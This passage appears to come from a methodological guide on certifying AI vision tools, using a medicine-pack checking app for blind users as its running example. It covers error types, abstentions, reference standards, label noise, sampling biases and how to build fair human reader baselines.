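A certifier can act on most of these error types. Frequent position errors would be a reason to exclude "where is it?" questions from the intended use, and safety violations might be a reason to refuse the certificate. However, the list puts nonexistent and misidentified objects under the same heading, so the invented glass and the mislabeled bleach would count as the same type of error. A certifier would do better to separate them.

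*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) sorts errors by where the model went wrong. For older models, it distinguishes objects the model never detected from those it misclassified and those it recognized but left out. For newer models, whose inner workings are not public, the researchers asked about the missing object to see whether the model could name it. These distinctions help a developer decide what to repair. They are less useful to a certifier, because the pan handle is just as dangerous whichever step failed, although they do show whether a follow-up question would have revealed the handle.

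*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) used 24 error types for film descriptions, including clumsy grammar and a pronoun for a character who hasn't been introduced. Those distinctions suit a broadcaster, but most would be irrelevant for the medicine-pack app.

### Whether judges agree on the types

A long list of error types is useful only if different people, or the same person on different days, would sort an error the same way. Rios and colleagues had two professional describers, one for German and one for Italian, score descriptions of some film clips twice without knowing which came from AI. Their overall star ratings were fairly stable, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.80 for German and 0.72 for Italian. They were less consistent in choosing error types. The overlap between the two rounds averaged 0.56 for German and 0.53 for Italian,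 where 1 means identical sets of labels. For the error type "contextual gap", kappa was 0.04, which is barely better than chance.

VIABLE reports better agreement, with a kappa of 0.849 between two annotators who audited 200 answers. But both annotators were researchers on the project, and they were checking answers into which an AI model had inserted a known failure. Their agreement that a planted error is present does not show that outsiders would agree on how to sort naturally occurring errors.

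AI judges did much worse at naming the type of failure. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models a video, a question and an answer with one planted failure, and allowed each model two guesses at its type. GPT-5.4 did best and was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the best open-source judge and about 17% for random guessing. When an answer contained two failures, GPT-5.4 named both in only 20.6% of cases. Omitted evidence was among the hardest types, which is worrying because a blind user has little chance of noticing an omission either. Giving the judge a fixed order of checks and tools for locating objects improved results by only 4.6 points on average.

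The judges were also biased. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the reference answer in 94.2% of comparisons, even after the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A certifier who uses an AI judge should therefore choose a different model from the one that powers the tool under test.

Until agreement improves, a short list of broad types is safer for a pass-or-fail decision. Finer labels can still help developers find faults.

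### When the tool gives no answer

An abstention does not fit into the two-by-two table. In a variant of the medicine-pack test, the app flags 171 of the 200 wrong packs, passes 9 and cannot read the other 20. Its sensitivity depends on how the tester treats those 20.

| Treatment of the 20 unread packs | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 171 ÷ 180 | 95% |
| Counted as misses | 171 ÷ 200 | 85.5% |
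| Counted as flags | 191 ÷ 200 | 95.5% |

Dropping indeterminate results is hard to justify. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, part of the reporting standard for diagnostic studies, warns that ignoring them biases the accuracy estimate if they do not occur at random. They would rarely be random here, since small print and shiny foil make a pack both harder to read and easier to misread. Researchers still leave out unusable images, as in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of retinal screening in Liberia. Indeterminate results can be common. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, the software could not grade 20.9% of 4,537 patients for retinopathy, and the human adjudicators could not grade 13.1%.

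As with IDx-DR, the choice between the other two rows depends on what the user does next. Under the intended-use statement, users should treat no answer as a mismatch. If they do, an unread wrong pack does no more harm than a flagged one, and 95.5% describes the app's safety. But when the app gives no answer to a user who lives alone and needs the medicine now, it has failed to help, and 85.5% better describes its usefulness. The FDA guidance similarly suggests that the maker report two sets of figures, one counting unclear results as positive and the other counting them as negative.

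If unread packs are counted as flags, the same rule must apply to correct packs, so each correct pack that goes unread becomes a false alarm. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this can matter with a scan for bladder cancer. Leaving out the 15% of scans that were inconclusive gave a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 99%. But patients with an inconclusive scan would need the same follow-up examination as those with a positive one. Counting the inconclusive scans as positive left sensitivity almost unchanged at 95%, while specificity fell to 83% and the positive predictive value to 58%.

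Counting every abstention as a miss rewards guessing. Suppose the maker changed the app to guess on the 20 unread packs and half the guesses were right. Sensitivity would rise from 85.5% to 90.5%, but the number of wrong packs passed would more than double, from 9 to 19. A certifier can prevent this by asking for the shares of wrong packs that were flagged, passed and unread, which here are 85.5%, 4.5% and 10%.

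The reason a result is inconclusive also matters. Shinkins and colleagues separate invalid results, such as a spoiled sample, from valid results that are unclear. A blurred photograph of a pack is invalid, and a second attempt may fix it. If the photograph is sharp but the label is torn, another attempt will be no clearer, so "I can't tell" is the right answer and a definite answer would be an error.

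### Weighting errors by severity

Simple counts give every error the same weight. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a description with the wrong seat number and the wrong suitcase color has two errors, though only the seat number would send someone to the wrong place. Severity weights are meant to correct this by making some errors count more than others.

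*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives an explicit formula for long written answers. A fact that the answer gets right earns 1 point, a partly right one 0.5, a missing one 0 and a contradicted one −2:

score = (right + 0.5 × partly right − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (right + partly right + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The kitchen description got two facts right, omitted one and contradicted two, so it scores (2 − 4) ÷ (2 + 1 + 4), or about −0.29. If the app had left out the knife and the bottle instead of getting them wrong, it would have scored 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. A wrong statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, which seems right for a mistake about bleach. But the advice to reach across the stove does not affect the score, because none of the five facts on the list covers it.

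The weights are value judgments. Valls and colleagues combined their hazards into a risk score from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.85 for construction and bad surfaces, 0.6 for stairs and crossings, and 0.3 for vehicles and crowds. A scene whose only hazard is a nearby vehicle is always rated "Safe". They reasoned that vehicles require awareness but do not directly block the way, though a pedestrian who can't see the car might rank it as the most serious hazard. They acknowledge that the weights need feedback from people with low vision. The 20 participants in their user study came from the general population.

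Error weights chosen for one use also cannot simply be applied to another. In the film study by Rios and colleagues, missing on-screen text lowered the experts' ratings less than any other error, but the text is the main thing a user needs from a medicine box.

Blind users of the medicine-pack app know best how false alarms affect them, and pharmacists know what harm a mix-up can do, so the two groups should set the weights together before testing begins. The maker should not set them, because the weights can determine whether the product passes. Among 10,000 packs at home, the app misses 10 wrong packs and raises 980 false alarms. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the misses contribute 100 points and the false alarms 980, so the maker will work on reducing false alarms. If a miss counts a hundred times as much, the misses contribute 1,000 points and matter slightly more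 than the false alarms.

Even with well-chosen weights, a single total can hide rare, serious errors. With a weight of 100 for each wrong pack passed, the app's total is 1,980 points. A rival that passed 20 wrong packs and never raised a false alarm would total 2,000, almost the same, but would expose users to twice as many wrong medicines.

In the hazard study, InstructBLIP's risk scores were closest to the human annotators' on average, with a mean error of 0.21, but it rated 66% of the moderate- and high-risk images as safe or low-risk. ViLT had the largest mean error, 0.44, but underrated only 2% of those images because it raised alarms on almost every image. Valls and colleagues therefore report the share of dangerous scenes missed alongside the average error. A certifier could go further and exclude the worst errors from the average. It would name each one in advance, such as passing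 the wrong strength of a blood thinner, and set a limit on it that good results elsewhere could not offset.

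## Establishing the right answer for each test case

A weak reference standard can make a tool look better or worse than it is, so a certifier needs to know how the testers established the right answers.

### Where the right answer comes from

The strongest reference is a physical fact that the testers control. If a tester takes a 10 mg box from a sealed carton, logs its code and hands it to a participant, nobody has to judge afterwards which pack it was. The main drawback is the work of buying, storing and logging the packs. This method fails if the tester mixes up the boxes, or if the staged packs are cleaner and less battered than those in people's homes.

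Many facts cannot be staged this way, but testers can still use a few known cases to check a weaker reference. *Machine learning for determining lateral flow device results* describes software that reads home Covid tests. The researchers made tests in a laboratory with a standardized amount of virus and used 50 images of them to train and qualify three doctors. The doctors then supplied the "most trusted" reading for a subset of the study's images.

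The next best reference is data from a better instrument than the tool's, such as the wider images and cross-sectional scans in the IDx-DR trial. This requires more equipment and often an extra appointment. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* used a three-dimensional scan of the retina as the reference. Specialists reading ordinary photographs found 82–85% of the eyes with swelling at the center of the retina but correctly cleared only 45–50% of the eyes without it. A model using the same kind of photograph found a similar share of the eyes with swelling and correctly cleared 80% of those without it. If the researchers had used the specialists' readings as the reference, they would have marked the model wrong on many eyes without swelling that it had classified correctly.

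A better instrument also detects things that are not visible in the tool's input. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, radiologists confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT scans, but only 1,981 of them (55%) were visible on the matching X-rays. Including the invisible ones can change a score considerably. One algorithm in *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* had an area under the curve of 0.77 against CT and 0.87 against abnormalities clearly visible on the X-ray. The intended use should determine which figure to use. The wrong tablet does the same harm whether or not the label was legible in the photograph, so a certifier of the medicine-pack app should count every wrong pack and report the legible ones separately.

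Testers can also wait for a later outcome, such as a cancer diagnosis. This takes years, and some participants drop out. The method fails when the condition changes in the meantime, since a cancer diagnosed two years after a scan may not have been visible on it. It would be nearly useless for the medicine-pack app, because many wrong tablets have no noticeable effect and people fall ill for other reasons.

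Where none of these is available, researchers often use an adjudicated panel. Several experts judge each case separately, then settle disagreements by discussion or by asking another expert. The drawback is the expert time this takes. In *Doctor's Orders*, a study of chest X-ray software, 203 of the 477 patients needed a second, joint reading. In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies that used panels, most often with three members. In 21% of the studies, they could not tell how the panel had reached its decisions.

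Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested how reproducible such panels are. Two separate panels of three radiologists judged the same 1,100 chest X-rays, first individually and then in anonymous online discussion. The table shows how closely the two panels agreed, on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement.

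| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | "Present" if any reader sees it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best method depends on why people disagree. Fractures are easy to miss but easy to confirm, so when one radiologist pointed one out, the others nearly always accepted it. A majority vote would often have overruled the only radiologist who had seen the fracture. Small print on a medicine box is probably similar, because a labeler who spots "10 mg" can simply show the others. Nodules require more judgment, and discussion did not improve agreement on them. Even where agreement was high, both panels could have missed the same fracture.

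The cheapest reference is a majority vote of ordinary labelers. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. But many people will confuse two boxes that look alike, and extra labelers add little when everyone tends to make the same mistake. Some medical products have been tested with fewer than three labelers. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to evaluate eye-imaging software. A single grader had labeled 17% of them, two graders 26%, and three or more 25%. The remaining studies did not specify the number.

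### When the tool is right and the labelers are wrong

If testers treat human judgment as the truth, they will mark the tool wrong wherever it is right and the labelers are wrong. Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* that AI that outperforms human readers will therefore appear inferior to them.

The effect can be large. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a formula for the sensitivity that a study would report. It assumes that the tool and the reference make their mistakes independently. With P for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is:

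apparent sensitivity = [P × Se(reference) × Se(tool) + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp(reference)) × (1 − Sp(tool))] ÷ [P × Se(reference) + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp(reference))]

The numerator is the share of all cases that both the reference and the tool label positive. The denominator is the share of all cases that the reference labels positive, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose that 10% of packs are wrong, the labelers have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a very good tool has 98% on both:

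(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.02) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.0891 ÷ 0.135 = 0.66

The study would report a sensitivity of 66% for a tool that catches 98% of wrong packs. Of 10,000 packs, 1,000 are wrong, and the labelers find 900 of them. They also mislabel 450 of the 9,000 right packs, which brings the number of packs labeled wrong to 1,350. The tool flags 891 of these and appears to miss 459, but 441 of the apparent misses are right packs that the tool judged correctly.

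Even a perfect tool could score only 67% against these labels. Apparent sensitivity falls further as wrong packs get rarer, because a larger share of the packs labeled wrong are actually right. At the home prevalence of 2%, the same tool and labelers would give an apparent sensitivity of 28%. Apparent specificity is barely affected (it is about 97% at 10% prevalence), since nearly all the packs labeled right are right.

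### When both make the same mistake

Sherwin considers independent errors a reasonable assumption if the tool and the reference work by different mechanisms. An app and a sighted labeler looking at the same blurred photograph do not meet that condition. In the most extreme case, a tool copies every answer the labelers give. It would score 100% on both measures, although its true scores are the labelers' own 90% and 95%. It would rank far above the better tool, whose apparent sensitivity is 66%.

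A study can overstate a new test's sensitivity even when the test and the reference standard share only some of their errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test detects 80% of cases, while the reference detects only half but gives no false positives. If the two err independently, the study correctly reports a sensitivity of 80%. If their results among diseased patients have a correlation of 0.4, the reported sensitivity rises to 96%, because both tests tend to miss the same people.

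Published results on AI fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies* pooled studies of software that looks for disease in images of the gut. Sensitivity averaged 90.5% when the reference was expert opinion and 79.8% when it was laboratory examination of tissue. But the two figures come from different studies of different patients, and the interval around the second runs from 38% to 96%.

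### A reference that changed the ranking

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, ran a commercial AI system on 257,671 Danish mammograms and compared it with the first radiologist to read each one. They initially counted cancers confirmed at the screening or within the next 24 months. With the AI threshold set to match the radiologists' specificity of 97.8%, sensitivity was 63.7% for the radiologists and 58.6% for the AI. When the researchers also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, both sensitivities fell, but the AI's was significantly higher than the radiologists'.

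The cancers in the original 24-month reference suggest why:

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Found by first radiologist | Found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the screening | 1,479 | 1,262 (85%) | 1,088 (74%) |
| Between screenings | 562 | 39 (7%) | 109 (19%) |

Doctors found the first group because radiologists had recalled those women for further tests. If the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists had passed, nobody examined her further, so the flag counted as a false alarm, even if she had cancer, unless the cancer surfaced within two years. The longer reference reduces the radiologists' advantage but may overstate the AI's accuracy. Elhakim and colleagues cite an earlier study of cancers that surfaced between screenings and had left at least faint signs on the mammogram. Among the cancers the AI flagged, it marked the right spot in only 58%. A flag in the wrong place still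 counts as a success if cancer appears later, so neither ranking shows which reader is better.

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift in Sweden. At 93% specificity, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. The radiologists outperformed all three AI systems at 12 and 24 months but were level with them at 36.

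Schurz and colleagues recommend 36 months as the shortest follow-up period that does not favor the radiologists. Their evidence is that the AI and the radiologists perform equally at 36 months, but this would show that the comparison is unbiased only if the two really were equally good. A better reason for 36 months is that Swedish women attend screening about every two years, so the period includes the next round and gives doctors another chance to find what everyone missed.

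### Repairing a weak reference

The simplest safeguard is to keep the tool's answers from the people who set the labels. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, three retina specialists graded every image without the AI output, reconsidered their disagreements after seeing one another's answers, and referred any that remained to a senior colleague. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that in 18% of studies, the panel had seen the result of the test under evaluation. They recommend withholding it, since the extra information may improve the panel's answers but may also bias them toward the tool. According to *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a critique of a veterinary study, the AI's own output helped determine the consensus that the study used as the correct answer.

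Testers can save expert time by rechecking only the cases where the tool and the original labels disagree. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, used this method, and its reviewers could also see the AI output.

The safety of rechecking only disagreements depends on how often the tool and the labelers make the same errors. In the example of 10,000 packs, the tool misses 20 wrong packs. If the labelers' errors are independent of the tool's, they also miss about two of those 20. If experts then settle every disagreement correctly, the tool's apparent sensitivity rises from 66% to 98.2%, close to the true 98%. But if all 20 look so much like the right packs that the labelers miss them too, there is no disagreement, so nobody rechecks them and the tool's apparent sensitivity is 100%.

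When the tool and the human agree, their answer may seldom be wrong in practice. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, a study of retinal disease, senior graders overturned the original decision in 12 cases where the two had disagreed and only one where they had agreed. A certifier can't assume this for a new tool, but could estimate how often both are wrong by rechecking a random sample of the agreements, which takes much less work than rechecking them all.

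A composite reference combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, such as calling a pack wrong if either a labeler or a barcode scan flags it. This assumes that the rule is sound. In the typhoid example, the new test's apparent sensitivity against a composite of two tests was about 53%, whether or not the new test shared errors with the first of them. That estimate is more stable than the one that jumped from 80% to 96%, but it is far below the true 80% because the composite includes the second test's false alarms.

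If testers know how accurate their reference is, they can use Sherwin's formulas to calculate the tool's real performance from its apparent performance. In one of his examples, a study of 110 patients gives a new test an apparent sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the corrected figures for the new test are 91% and 86%. If the reference instead has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, the corrected figures are 85% and 100%. The formula gives an impossible 101.5% for that last specificity, which shows that the assumptions do not quite fit the data. A maker who could choose the reference's assumed accuracy could therefore change the result substantially.

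Latent class models treat the right answer as hidden and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several tests. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of those patterns must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. If the tests' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), so the model can be solved. Allowing for shared errors between each pair of tests, separately for positive and negative cases, adds six more unknowns, and the model no longer has a unique solution.

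Researchers then have to add assumptions. In an example from bowel cancer screening, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* assumes that two uses of the same test are equally accurate, that the reference never gives a false positive, and that its errors are independent of the test's. These assumptions may be sensible for a cancer diagnosis, but a medicine app and two sighted labelers could all confuse the same two boxes, and a latent class model would count their shared mistake as evidence of the right answer. Latent class results therefore seem better suited to checking a certification study than to deciding its outcome.

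Testers can also report how uncertain the labels are. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends grouping cases by how strongly the labelers agreed and reporting each group's results, size, share of positive cases and number of labelers. If an app scored 99% on packs where everyone agreed and 60% on packs that split the labelers, the certifier would know that the labels might explain part of the difference. For yes-or-no tasks, the paper advises against judging a model by its overall score alone if that score is below 80%. Dropping the disputed cases is worse, because they tend to be the hard ones. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly recommend against it, but they found that only 5% of studies had asked experts how certain they were.

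### Choosing the cases

Even with perfect labels, a test is of little use if the tool was trained on the same cases. Suppose a developer photographs 100 packs ten times each and splits the 1,000 photographs at random into training and test sets. Nearly every pack in the test set will also appear in the training set, so the score will be a poor guide to how the tool performs on new packs. Chen and colleagues warn that randomly splitting one database can inflate performance in this way, as can taking both sets from the same site. Chalkidou and colleagues prefer test images from distant institutions to newer images from the same ones, partly because the same people return for screening. For the medicine-pack app, the testers should collect packs from homes and pharmacies that the developer never used, and keep the photographs private so that they don't enter a later model's training data.

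Repeated use can spoil a private test set too. If the maker tries 20 versions of the app on the same packs and submits the one that scores best, part of that score will be due to luck. Chalkidou and colleagues recommend limiting the number of versions and deciding in advance how to choose them.

Ideally, testers would include every pack that participants pick up over some period, or a random sample of them. If 2% of packs are wrong, they would need 10,000 packs to get 200 wrong ones. They can use fewer by keeping all the wrong packs and a random sample of the right ones. Schurz and colleagues tested this approach with 867 examinations showing cancer and 4,334 without. After they weighted the examinations without cancer back up to their real share, the results closely matched those from the full set of about 40,900 examinations.

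The two groups must come from the same source, though. When Schurz and colleagues took cancer cases from one manufacturer's machines and healthy cases from another's, they could make the same AI systems look significantly better or worse. A similar problem would arise if testers photographed wrong packs in an office and right ones in people's kitchens.

Spectrum bias can remain even when the photographs come from one place. Suppose 160 of the 200 wrong packs in the medicine-pack test are a different medicine and 40 are the right medicine in the wrong strength. If the app flags 158 of the different medicines and 32 of the wrong strengths, its overall sensitivity is 95%, but it catches only 80% of the wrong strengths. If half of all mix-ups at home involve strength, its sensitivity there is about 89%.

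Verification bias arises when testers establish the right answer for only some results. Among 10,000 packs at home, the app flags 1,170 and passes 8,830. Suppose the testers check every flagged pack but only a random tenth of the others. They find all 190 wrong packs that the app caught and, on average, one of the ten it missed. Without a correction, sensitivity appears to be 190 out of 191, or 99.5%, instead of 95%. Specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%, because the testers have counted all the false alarms but only a tenth of the correct passes.

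This mistake is easy to make when checking is expensive. *Symptom checkers*, a 2026 review of apps that advise people on whether to seek care, found no study in earlier reviews that had followed up all participants, or even a random sample of those the app rated low priority. Anyone whose illness the app had missed would be in that low-priority group.

Because the tenth was random, the testers can correct the figures by counting each checked pass ten times, which recovers the 95% and 90% on average. But the corrected sensitivity depends on a single missed pack. Finding none would be about as likely as finding one and would put sensitivity at 100%, while finding two would put it at 90%. To estimate sensitivity precisely, the testers would have to check many more of the packs the app passed.

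## Measuring how well people do the same task

Once the testers know which packs are wrong, they can score people and the app against the same answers. The app's 95% sensitivity would look poor if sighted people caught 99% of the wrong packs and good if they caught 85%. But people's scores depend heavily on the test conditions. A maker could get a flattering comparison by hurrying the people, shrinking the photographs or choosing people who rarely do the task.

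### Choosing the people and the conditions

The people in the baseline should resemble those who would otherwise do the job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with human abilities in general, suggests a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would be wrong for retinal software, because most adults can't grade a retinal photograph and even a poor program might beat them. It is about right for the medicine-pack app, since reading a label takes no special training. The app's sample should include older people, because the person a blind user would otherwise ask may well be an older spouse.

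Training and pay also affect the score. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, recommends letting readers practice on normal and abnormal cases that are not in the test. Without practice, people may get the first few packs wrong only because they misunderstood the instructions. But volunteers who have studied look-alike boxes for an hour no longer represent ordinary volunteers. Paying per pack gives people a reason to hurry, while paying by the hour gives them little reason to try hard. Testers can mix in a few very easy cases to catch anyone who isn't paying attention.

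Deciding what the people should see is harder. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving them the same instructions, response format and outside tools as the AI system. Sighted volunteers would then judge the same photographs as the app, including blurred ones and ones showing the back of the box. This is a fair test of reading photographs, but at home a sighted person would pick up the box and turn it over, and would probably make far fewer mistakes. A maker could truthfully say that its app matches people on the photographs even if it does much worse than a person holding the box. Testers should measure people both ways to find out how much accuracy is lost by relying on photographs.

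Outsiders can judge these choices only if the testers publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Testers following it should report who the human participants were, how they were recruited and got to perform, what they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. Testers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers chemistry and biology, but these items would suit a perception tool just as well.

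### How much the viewing conditions matter

Most vision benchmarks would not meet that standard. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test AI models with questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those did not say how many people took part. One report stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original studies may have been careful, but the reports don't give enough detail to tell.

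The researchers then tested how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and recruited 100 people online at $14 an hour. Each person answered 240 questions. Participants first adjusted a box on the screen to match a credit card, so that the images would be the same physical size on every monitor. They saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

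| Time with the image | When people read the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before and after | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen beat the people in the first row, but only six beat the people in the last. No certifier would accept a human baseline based on an 80-millisecond glimpse, so the 14-point range overstates how far a maker could shift the result. The 5-point difference between the last two rows is more worrying because both used test methods that seem reasonable.

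The answer format mattered even more. When another 33 people answered 192 of the questions with the original two to five options, accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points lower than with two options. Part of that drop comes from guessing, since a guess is right half the time with two options and about a quarter of the time with the original options.

The largest discrepancy involved V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but people in the new experiment reached only 60.6% under the best conditions, even though they had fewer options to choose from. The comparison is rough because the experiment used only 96 of the V* questions. People probably scored lower because they could not zoom in. Enlarging the images from 2.5 to 6.7 inches wide raised accuracy across all benchmarks by only 2.7 points, which suggests that some details were too small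 to see at any size tested.

Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, letting people take their time, and giving people and models the same items and answer options. Where small details matter, people should be able to zoom in, or researchers should report that the display limited their score. For the medicine-pack app, volunteers should therefore know the medicine and strength before they see the photograph and be able to enlarge the print.

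### Reader studies with many readers and many cases

In a reader study, several people judge the same set of cases. Researchers need many cases because some are harder than others, and many readers because some are better at the task or more cautious than others. Having many cases does not make up for having few readers, or vice versa.

Suppose a different set of 200 wrong packs would typically change the volunteers' average sensitivity by 2 points, and a different group of five volunteers would change it by 3. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

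| Volunteers | Wrong packs | Error from the packs | Error from the volunteers | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 2.0 points | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.6 points | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 200 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |

Using ten times as many packs makes the baseline less uncertain, but not by as much as using four times as many volunteers. A confidence interval that reflects only the number of packs would therefore make the baseline look far more certain than it is. The FDA guidance recommends intervals that account for both readers (here, the volunteers) and cases (the packs).

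The guidance applies this design to software that marks suspicious spots on scans for a doctor to consider. US rules require the makers of such software to show that it improves readers' performance, so the readers judge cases both with and without it. In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. The readers should represent the doctors who will use the product, which a few colleagues from one clinic would not do.

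The order of the readings can bias the result. If doctors always read a scan alone and then immediately again with the software's marks, any improvement could come from the extra time. Some might also be less thorough the first time because they know that help is coming. The FDA suggests skipping the second reading for a random share of cases and telling doctors which ones only after they finish the first reading. Another option is a crossover design, in which doctors read half of the cases with the software and half without, wait at least four weeks so that they forget the images, and then read each half the other way.

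The comparison is usually with a doctor working alone. For software meant to act as a second reader, the guidance also allows a comparison with two doctors reading the same scan. This test is harder because a second doctor would find some of what the first one missed.

A petition to the FDA, on which the think tank NCHR (2026) commented in February, would exempt several kinds of radiology software from premarket notification. If the FDA grants it, makers would no longer have to submit a reader study before selling such software.

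### Why an average of readers can mislead

A certifier will often want a single human score to compare with the tool's. The obvious method, averaging the readers' sensitivities and specificities separately, can produce a score worse than any individual reader's.

Suppose two volunteers judge the packs. One flags anything doubtful, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 50%. The other flags a pack only when sure it is wrong, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. Their average is 74% on both measures. But they may be equally good at telling right packs from wrong ones and differ only in their thresholds, in which case their results are two points on the same ROC curve.

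A standard model makes this precise. It assumes that the impression a pack makes on a reader follows one bell curve for right packs and another, of the same width, for wrong packs. The distance between the two curves measures the reader's skill:

skill = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(98%) is 2.05. Both volunteers have a skill of 2.05. At a specificity of 74%, where z is 0.64, a reader with that skill has z(sensitivity) = 2.05 − 0.64 = 1.41, which is a sensitivity of about 92%, compared with the average of 74%.

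Now suppose a rival app scores 80% on both measures. This beats the volunteers' average, but the app's skill is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, which is lower than either volunteer's. If its maker adjusted the threshold to match the cautious volunteer's 98% sensitivity, the app's specificity would be about 36%, compared with the volunteer's 50%. If the maker instead matched the other volunteer's 98% specificity, the app would catch about 36% of wrong packs, compared with that volunteer's 50%.

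Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) argue in *Docs are ROCs* that this error consistently favors AI. They cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing AI with people used such averages. They instead propose a method from meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies. The method treats each reader's two-by-two table as a small study and fits one summary ROC curve to all the tables.

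Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied this method to a well-known comparison of an AI model with 22 dermatologists judging skin lesions. The dermatologists' average fell below the AI's curve, so the AI seemed better, but only four of the 22 did worse than that average. The area under the dermatologists' summary curve was 0.97 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the AI. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each dermatologist's results by eye from a published graph, and the area covers thresholds that no dermatologist used.

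Their method also shows when a study has too few readers. One study of pneumonia on chest X-rays had reported that an AI model was significantly better than the average of four radiologists. In the reanalysis, the area under the curve was 0.77 for the AI and 0.73 for the radiologists. The radiologists' interval ran from 0.66 to 0.83, so four readers were too few to support the claim.

The FDA guidance handles thresholds differently, by having each reader make a yes-or-no decision and then rate the case on a finer scale of up to 100 points. Researchers can plot an ROC curve from each reader's ratings and average the curves. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that radiologists never use such a scale in practice and only report whether, for example, a nodule is present. The same objection applies to the medicine packs, since a blind person who asks for help wants a yes or no rather than a score.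 A summary curve based on yes-or-no answers therefore seems better for the app, if the study has enough volunteers and also shows each person's result.

### Whom the tool should match

Even a well-measured baseline depends on whose performance is measured. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices leaves that choice open. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency suggests comparing a device with either an expert panel, whose agreed answer would stand for accepted good practice, or "a median clinician in practice". The agency also asks whether to use generalists or specialists, and says the right comparison might be the clinician and device working together as a "human-AI team".

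An expert panel sets the highest baseline because its members can correct one another's mistakes. That baseline may be reasonable when an error could kill someone, but panels rarely read routine scans. The panel must not also supply the reference answers, because it would then score 100% by definition. The FDA's radiology guidance separates the clinicians who supply those answers from the clinicians being measured.

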